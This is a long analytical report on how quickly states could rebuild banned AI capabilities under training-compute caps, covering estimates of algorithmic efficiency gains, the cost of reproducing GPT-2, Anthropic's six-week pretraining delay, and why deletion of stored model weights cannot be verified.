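Without testing, weapons designers can become overconfident within a few years. The United States voluntarily paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Designers who remembered the pause told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues had come to trust the computer programs more as it went on, especially after some senior staff left. A later underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. At a 1993 meeting of 22 leading current and former Los Alamos staff, organised by the laboratory, several feared that a permanent end to testing would make designers overconfident again.

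A loss of confidence matters most for refined designs. A state that needs a light, reliable warhead for a missile cannot tolerate much doubt about whether it will work, while a state willing to accept a heavy, inefficient bomb can leave a wide margin for error.

The judgement needed for refined designs lasts about as long as the careers of the people who have it. Training a designer can take ten years, so a laboratory has to begin replacing its experts well before they retire. After some leave, the rest can still teach newcomers if there is real work to practise on.

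Production skill can disappear sooner, because it may depend on a few workers and a single plant. The Fogbank process was lost within about two decades of its last use. The NNSA's earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead had similar trouble, running about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. GAO attributed part of the delay to restarting a neglected production complex and training its technicians.

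Published physics and the knowledge that a bomb is possible survive even when design knowledge is lost. Records last as long as someone looks after them, but they become less useful once nobody remembers what they leave out. Fissile material lasts far longer than a designer's career. Plutonium-239, the plutonium isotope used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

The time that forgetting can add is also limited. A state that had lost all its tacit knowledge would be roughly in the position of a newcomer, and the four countries that followed the United States took four to nine years to reach a first test, including the time spent producing fissile material. The earlier calculation assumed that forgetting adds 30 days to preparation time every year, but the yearly increase is probably not constant. If large AI training runs depend on similar skills, preparation time would grow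 slowly while experienced people remained, grow faster as they left, and then level off near the time a capable newcomer would need.

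## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

The training compute needed for a rebuild can keep falling while unused skill decays, as long as someone keeps improving methods or data. Published estimates of the efficiency factor g imply that the compute needed for a given capability halves in anywhere from six weeks to seven years.

The estimates differ so much because the data are thin. Anson Ho, who studies AI trends at Epoch AI, explains that researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

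### Two ways of measuring

The direct way to measure g is to choose a test score and find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. If the minimum was 100 units of compute one year and 20 the next, g is 5. With more than two models, researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and draw a line of best fit.

This method requires no theory of how compute produces capability, but it only works if the starting model used compute reasonably efficiently. If its developer wasted compute, the next model looks like a breakthrough. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would be about 240 million-fold in a year, but Ho doubts that the gap reflects real progress at all.

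The other way is to fit an equation that relates capability to training compute and release date, then work out how much of the improvement over time remains after accounting for the growth in compute. This can use every model in a dataset instead of only the record holders, but the estimate depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship. Compute also grew and methods improved over the same years, often at the same companies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

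### Estimates from fitted equations

The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted an equation to more than 200 test results from models dating from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well a model predicts text, so the study covers only pretraining. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Later writers usually round this to 3.

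The 90 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a g of 64 down to 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a narrower interval for the same study, equivalent to a g of 1.8 to 6.3, and Ho attributes the wider one to updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar range for g, roughly 2 to 6.

The equation treats all companies as having equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, which would reduce g from 2.8 to about 1.1. But Whitfill's own 2025 estimate, made with two colleagues, was also about 3, with a range from 2 to 40.

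Each benchmark is useful for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. When the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their results show how much harder one is than the other, so a chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect old models with new ones. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

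They then related each model's score, S, to its training compute, F:

S = k log(F) + b

The logarithm is natural. The constant k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of several sizes, so differences in score should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score.

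With k fixed, the team could calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, so g is about 6.

The weak point is k, because the team estimated it from only twelve models. With the value from Llama 3.1, g would be about 20, and with the value from Llama 2, about 4. The confidence intervals for the three generations together run from 1 to 50. When the team estimated k from all models with known compute, g fell to between 2.7 and 3.5. They consider this approach biased towards slow progress, because newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute.

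The team left out models they knew were distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. Including them changed the estimate little, giving a g of about 5.

### Estimates from the cheapest models

Ho and colleagues tried the direct method as a check. They sorted models into ten overlapping bands of similar capability and measured how fast the lowest training compute in each band fell. The declines ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They considered this method less reliable than the equation and put it in an appendix.

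Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft agreement, gave the direct method more credit in a December 2025 analysis. He argued that it used more models than the twelve used to estimate k. He also saw no reason to exclude distilled models, since developers who are catching up will normally use existing models.

Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He drew a separate line for each five-point step on the index. The median line gave a g of 16. When he averaged the lines, with more weight on those he trusted, he got 57, which he rounded to 60.

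A few very steep lines pull the average up. For example, the line for models scoring at least 45 points is based on six models released within seven months, and implies that compute needs fell 30,000-fold a year. Some starting points are also too high. GPT-4, which scored about 21, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10 and 15 points, but models trained with less compute had probably passed at least some of those marks earlier. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimated overall that g was about 20, with an 80 percent chance that it lay between 2 and 200.

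Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the benchmark-stitching paper, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. He thought their developers had made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of compute, so any model that later matched them would look efficient. He suggested separate figures for catching up with models like these and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

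Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. He thought the average had still fallen considerably for the removal of two models, and he preferred the median. He still expected the method to exaggerate progress. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their scores but moves some of the computing from training to use.

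Scher considers that last point minor for dangerous uses, because running a model for one task is usually cheap. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a twentyfold fall in the compute needed to score 65 on the index, and Shah predicted about thirteenfold. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for this kind of progress. The disagreement over inefficient models therefore matters much less than the choice between Scher's average and his median.

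### Prices and an overall estimate

Prices are another source of evidence, because companies publish them even when they keep compute secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

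Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. After the team also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives this figure as 3.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

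The agreement with the older estimate of 3 is probably a coincidence, because these prices are for running a model, and g describes the compute needed to train one. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer, so running costs can fall while training compute rises. The same paper cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. The price figures are more useful for estimating how many chips a state would need to use a restored model widely.

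In February 2026, Ho reviewed most of this evidence and gave a best guess of 10 for g, covering both pretraining and post-training, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He described the evidence as shoddy, but he doubted that several different approaches would all show rapid progress by chance. He also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute, the improvement corresponds to a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

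Ho found his own estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times as efficient. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few methods that save more compute as training runs get larger.

The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a training cap stays effective. The last column below applies each central estimate to Grok 4's training compute and the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP:

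| Estimate | Models covered | Central g | Range given | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 | 6.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted equation | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 3.5 |
| Ho's best guess at Epoch AI | Review of earlier studies | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.7 |
| Scher's overall judgement | 2023–2025, with earlier studies | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.1 |

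Ho's 80 percent range implies that a developer could legally match Grok 4 in about 19 months to nine years. Barnett uses a range of 3 to 60 for g and concludes that if efficiency kept improving at such rates, a single consumer GPU might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would no longer work.

### Rates for restoring and for surpassing

Most of these figures describe catch-up progress, which is algorithmic progress on a capability that some model has already reached. The direct method can measure only this kind, because each line starts with the first model to reach a given score. Catch-up progress is the right measure for restoring a banned model whose weights are gone, because it indicates how much less compute the model would take now than it did the first time.

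Surpassing the best models depends on progress at the frontier, meaning the improvement that better methods would bring to those models with the same compute. Nobody can observe this directly, because measuring how much compute today's methods save on a new capability requires knowing how much the old methods would have needed, and nobody carried out that training run. Researchers usually estimate it by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

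An equation from Ho and colleagues implies that at fixed compute, better methods and data raise the best score by about 0.3 a year, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5. With compute growing as well, the best models gained about 0.55 a year. By that rough measure, a state whose training compute never grew would advance at a little over half the usual speed, taking almost two years instead of one to make a gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A direct comparison of models with similar compute gave a higher median, about 0.4 a year. All these figures come from a period when developers could test new methods in ever larger training runs, which a cap would prevent.

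Scher suggests that catch-up could be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer that is catching up can learn from the outputs of existing models and knows that the goal is achievable. But he also suggests that frontier progress could be worth more than it appears. If extra compute brings steadily smaller gains at the frontier, a modest improvement in methods could replace a vast amount of compute. The highest published rates, such as Scher's 16 and 60, should therefore be used to estimate how soon a state could restore a capability. They provide little evidence of how soon it could build something new.

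### The cost of rebuilding GPT-2

GPT-2 offers an example of rebuilding a model's capability without its original weights. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At the rental price of the time, $8 an hour per device, this cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs *nanochat*, a public project for training small language models cheaply. Its contributors compete to train a model that beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in the shortest time.

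In January 2026, Karpathy did it in about three hours on one machine with eight H100s, for around $73. He described this as a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. By March, the time was down to two hours and the cost to $48, partly because a contributor had switched to a different dataset.

The figure of 2.5 is too high to use as g because it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Removing that effect requires an estimate of GPT-2's training compute, which is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many passes it made through the training data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) assumes ten. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and about 10.7 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training data, and training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so ten passes would have taken about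 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A copy of the project's notes on Mintlify, a documentation site, lists 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for the January run.

With these figures, the fall in cost splits into three parts:

| | 2019 | January 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed for each dollar of hourly rent (trillion operations per second) | 52 | 330 | 6.3 times |
| Share of the rated speed used | 12% | 50% | 4.2 times |
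| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 22 times |

The three factors multiply to just under 600. Only the last, a 22-fold fall over seven years (about 1.6-fold a year), belongs in g. The share of rated speed used affects K, the useful speed of a state's chips. The rental price is not in the formula for reconstitution time, though it matters to anyone with a small budget.

The 12 percent for 2019 looks suspiciously low. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to an essay on algorithmic progress, lists published figures for well-known training runs that range from 30 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2024. If OpenAI had also managed 30 percent, GPT-2 would have taken about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the saving in compute would be 56-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. The eight H100s would then have needed about a week to train GPT-2 with 2019 methods,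 compared with not quite three days on the lower estimate of its compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the 600-fold saving differently, into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that gets more out of the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and offers the numbers only as a plausible split. His factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, or 1.7-fold a year, which is within the range calculated above.

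Byrnes also argues that engineering to keep chips busy cannot produce exponential progress for long, because no chip can run above 100 percent of its capacity. He suspects that some estimates count this work twice. When a company adds chips, for example, utilisation may drop because the chips spend more time waiting for each other, and engineers may then restore it to its old level. Byrnes would count that as growth in compute. He thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, may have also counted it as better methods when he guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

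Results from a related competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, support a rate well below tenfold for models of this size. Contributors train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy, using the same kind of machine and data. Gundlach estimates from the results that the computing needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that Whitfill's separate analysis of the competition found a yearly fall of 1.6- to 1.7-fold with the data held constant.

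There are two reasons to expect a higher figure for frontier models. First, the GPT-2 comparison leaves out nearly all progress in post-training, which Ho's best guess includes. For example, Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. Second, Grok 4 took about ten million times as much compute as Karpathy's January run, and some of the most important methods save little in runs as small as his.

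The speedrun's progress was also far from steady. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold reduction in 22 months, or more than sixfold a year. METR examined all 77 records and traced a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from existing papers and software. Adapted techniques contributed another factor of 3, and new inventions only 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from techniques that existed before anyone applied them to this task. A state that resumed training a banned model after several years could likewise adopt everything others had worked out in the meantime, even if nobody had trained such a model since the limits began.

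## Whether efficiency keeps improving when large training runs are banned

Efficiency might improve more slowly under a training cap than it did while training runs were growing. Researchers might be unable to test some methods, and the methods that save the most compute in large runs would be less useful to a developer limited to small ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows a model from the economics of innovation, with the compute available for experiments, E, as the only input. If A is the efficiency of current methods, then in simplified form:

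dA/dt = E × A^(1−β)

β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If β is above zero and E stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. For example, if β is 1 and efficiency triples in the first year, each later year adds only as much as the first did, so methods are 7 times as efficient after three years. If efficiency had tripled every year (a steady g of 3), they would be 27 times as efficient.

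But a cap on the size of a single run doesn't necessarily reduce E. Final training used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a ban on large final runs would free those chips for experiments. Whether efficiency keeps improving therefore depends heavily on how large the experiments have to be.

### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose methods that the developers had used or cited as inspiration, rather than the most famous ones. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

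Nine of the 36 took almost no compute. Several of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them with a few training steps, though this may take many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Training the transformer and all the comparison models took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. Eight H100s running at half their rated speed could repeat that work in under three hours.

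Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations took no more compute than GPT-2's training run, roughly 10^21 FLOP, or a thousandth of the MIRI draft's cap. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, half as many as in the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that states would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

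However, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, excluding innovations that took almost no compute. Both grew much faster than chips became cheaper. A cap would therefore have blocked recent innovations more often than older ones. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress. The MIRI draft also sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, but applies it to each training run separately. Barnett adds up all the runs in a paper, so fewer innovations would break the draft's rule than his totals suggest.

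His totals cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, post-training, and the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. They also leave out much of the later testing to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, which can take far more compute than inventing it. But the researchers in his sample had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and give up on weak ideas sooner.

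Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the transformer has the same weight as a small change in how a network rescales its numbers. Losing half the innovations on the list could therefore remove very little of the efficiency gains or almost all of them, depending on which innovations were lost.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much compute each innovation saves. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million weights, replacing one modern component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute the models needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The total reduction was less than a hundredfold, even with published estimates for methods they could not test, such as better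 data. The older equation by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training networks of several sizes. They compared a modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an earlier design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its savings grow with the size of the training run.

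They identified a second such innovation in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more data. A rule published in 2020 favoured larger networks too heavily. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, developers increase both in equal proportion. The earlier rule wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones.

The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. At that size, they estimate that the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,400. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two innovations whose savings depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

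The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from experiments about five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs it is meant to describe, and a small error in the trend grows over that distance. If the saving rises as a power of compute, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 0.1 changes it by a factor of 3.2. When the team varied the estimated difference between the two designs' trends by 25 percent in each direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But the team found little earlier research on how to train large LSTMs, and acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap between the designs.

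Their result creates a problem for estimates of g. Suppose a company keeps one transformer design and trains it with 4.1 times as much compute every year. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't grow. For reconstitution time, the right comparison is with the best methods available when the limits begin. Some of the progress in the older estimate of 2.8 would therefore disappear if training runs stopped growing.

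This objection is weaker against estimates, such as Scher's, that use the models trained with the least compute, because the training runs they compare became smaller over time. However, the developers of those models could copy methods that richer companies had already tested in large runs.

Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago also found that the largest gains depend on scale (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). They traced methods through successive versions of well-documented models, then tested several on a reduced GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three methods that help at any size together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, makes better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations, so in the formula for reconstitution time it raises K instead of lowering C.

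*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the scale-dependent methods either did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. The paper puts the transformer's gain for large models at 10- to 50-fold, but that figure comes from earlier research because its own experiments used only a small model. It is therefore weaker evidence of how savings change with model size than the LSTM comparison is.

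### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. This can be consistent with Barnett's findings, because Barnett estimated how much compute a method takes to develop, while they estimated how much it saves in use. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but saves the most in large runs. It also beat the LSTM in small experiments, so researchers working under a cap would probably have noticed it.

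Researchers barred from large training runs might well have missed the Chinchilla correction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took years to appear because the mistake it fixed hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because exposing the mistake took a series of massive runs.

Researchers can also publish a method long before it becomes useful. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019, when most of the models used to test it were too small to benefit. It became important as models grew. Under a cap, a method like this could remain unused in the literature until a state left the agreement and applied it at full scale. That would help an open programme with 100,000 chips more than a covert one limited to small runs. However, researchers would probably discard a method that made small models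 worse.

The effect of a ban also depends on how high the cap is. The researcher Tom Davidson objected to the Chicago team's conclusion, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising scale-dependent methods. If so, the MIRI draft's cap would allow many of these experiments. A hundred H100s running for a month at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is under the cap, although a single run of that size would need the inspectors' approval. The cap is also nearly 80 times larger than the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. Developers could still find and use another method like the transformer, but not one whose benefits appear only above 10^24 FLOP.

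DeepSeek shows how a company can adapt to a shortage of chips. American export controls limited its access to the best hardware, yet the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods depended on scale. DeepSeek also used far more compute than a deep limit would allow, since that training run would have exceeded the MIRI draft's cap.

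Evidence from training runs that stayed the same size suggests that g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, is fairly low. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, the efficiency of learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The NanoGPT speedrun implies a g of 1.6 to 2.2. If g is between 1.3 and 2.2, it would take roughly 8 to 24 years before a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained within the MIRI draft's cap, compared with 2.7 years at Ho's best guess of 10.

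Those low rates mostly exclude post-training, which could keep improving under a cap on new pretraining runs. Progress might also stay fast for the first few years, while developers applied what the largest companies had discovered before the limits began. So g seems more likely to start high and decline than to drop on the first day.

### A new method that needs little compute

A completely different kind of AI could make these rates irrelevant. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an older scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from something other than language models. He thinks the new approach would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute, so researchers could test ideas much faster than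 they can now.

If he is right, C would drop all at once instead of shrinking by a factor of g each year, and it could fall below any threshold inspectors can enforce. A ban on large training runs would do little to prevent the discovery, because researchers would not need large runs to make it.

Judging by the historical record, big jumps in efficiency are rare. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. They describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by an occasional new design. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances the Chicago team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so it helped the developers with the most chips, which is the opposite of the effect Byrnes fears.

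However, this record comes entirely from neural language models, and Byrnes is predicting a departure from them. One major change of design in about a decade is also too little evidence to estimate how often such changes occur. If limits lasted for decades, there would be time for another. The transformer took little compute to invent, which gives some support to Byrnes's worry that a cap would not prevent the next major change. He also claims that a new approach would need very little compute, but no working system yet supports that prediction.

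### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed a large training run while its other research continued. Its chief executive announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

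Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a six-week pause to make little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. Lifland points out that research and development did not stop during the pause, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

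Another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, has a larger effect in the same model. If the company continued this practice as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay two later milestones by about two and four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A repeated wait slows the research itself, while a single pause in pretraining mainly postpones the use of its results.

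Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that a company could catch up after a longer restriction on pretraining because it would still have a reason to develop better methods, even if it could not use them yet. Once the restriction ended, or the company broke it, the company could apply them all at once and perhaps return close to its earlier path. They call this accumulated, unused progress an overhang. They also think that current pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers.

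The formula for reconstitution time gives a rough estimate of the effect. Over six weeks, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 12 percent at g = 3 and by 23 percent at g = 10. In the earlier example of a 145-day training run, these reductions would recover 17 and 34 of the 42 days lost, respectively. Other research during the pause could recover more.

A six-week pause at one company is weak evidence about the effects of a strict limit on training runs. Anthropic's competitors kept working, and it set no cap on the size of its own experiments. The two-to-three-day figure is also a forecast, and covers only the delay in pretraining. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. This could slow its research further. The pause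 might also have slowed Anthropic less than it appeared to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

During a ban lasting years, unlike a six-week pause, developers would accumulate many methods without being able to test them together at full size. Savings from different methods don't always multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had measured separately, they expected a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM and got 7.9-fold. If a state left an agreement after accumulating years of untested methods, its first large run might take several times as much compute as it had planned.

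## What stored model weights preserve

A state that had kept the weights of its best model could regain that model's capability at once, for the cost of running it, without relying on its first new training run. It could also train the old model further or use the model's outputs to train a different one.

Stored weights are as easy to copy as a nuclear weapon's blueprint and almost as ready to use as a warhead, a combination with no close equivalent in nuclear weapons. A stored warhead also gives a state its old capability at once, but its materials age, and the United States ran into the Fogbank problem because it had to refurbish old warheads. A blueprint doesn't age in that way, but someone still has to build the weapon, which took the Soviet and British teams four or five years even with detailed descriptions of the American bomb. A drive holding weights can fail, but a copy on another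 drive works exactly as well as the original, and running the model doesn't use it up.

### File sizes and the chips needed to run a model

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which would fit on a laptop's drive. File size depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely each one is stored. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*, and stores most of them in about four bits each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has about a quarter as many weights, but its 16-bit version takes up almost as much space.

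The file sizes below come from Akash Network, a cloud computing company. The last column divides them by the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100:

| Model | Number of weights | File size | H100s needed to hold the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | About 750 billion | 1.51 TB | 19 |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | About 750 billion | 0.76 TB | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 0.16 TB | 2 |

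These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they process. AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight newer GPUs with more memory. But Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to users. Even 64 is less than 1 percent of the 10,000 GPUs at the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

The figures also show how hard it would be to control a dangerous model through its hardware. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little for Kimi K3 but enough for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200s, which have the same rated speed but 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold either model. A limit based on computing speed therefore doesn't reliably prevent a small cluster from running a large model.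 Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

### Why a state cannot prove that it has deleted a model

If states agreed to withdraw a model that had turned out to be dangerous, inspectors would have to establish that no copy of its weights remained anywhere, which a search cannot prove. A state that deleted one copy in front of them would lose nothing as long as another existed, whereas dismantling a warhead would leave it with one fewer. Training also leaves so many copies and checkpoints that even the developer might struggle to account for them all.

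Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He points out that a state could delete every copy and still be unable to convince other states that it had. A cautious rival would assume that any state that had trained a model still had it, and would plan for that state to rebuild very quickly. A state that had deleted its copies would be slower to rebuild than its rivals believed.

Since inspectors can't confirm that the file is gone, they would have to control the chips that could run it. Barnett suggests looking for prohibited work, such as AI research, or checking that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters. The monitoring might also come too late, because copies could have spread before it began. If the developer had published the weights, nobody would know who held them. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier never to train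 such a model.

A less drastic option is to keep a model but remove its dangerous abilities through unlearning, which means training the finished model to lose its knowledge of a particular subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates current techniques as insufficient and estimates that better ones would take one to five years to develop. It warns that the problem may be intractable for advanced models, where dangerous and useful knowledge can overlap. In some cases, the unlearning would also have to withstand later attempts to train the knowledge back in. Unlearning would not affect any unaltered copy that a state had kept.

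### How stored weights become less useful

Stored weights don't decay, but they contain only information from the model's training data. After five years of limits, an old model would have no information about programs written after that data ended, which would matter a good deal if a state wanted to use it for cyberattacks. Users can include newer documents in each request, and further training can update the model. General skills such as reasoning and programming probably become outdated more slowly than facts do.

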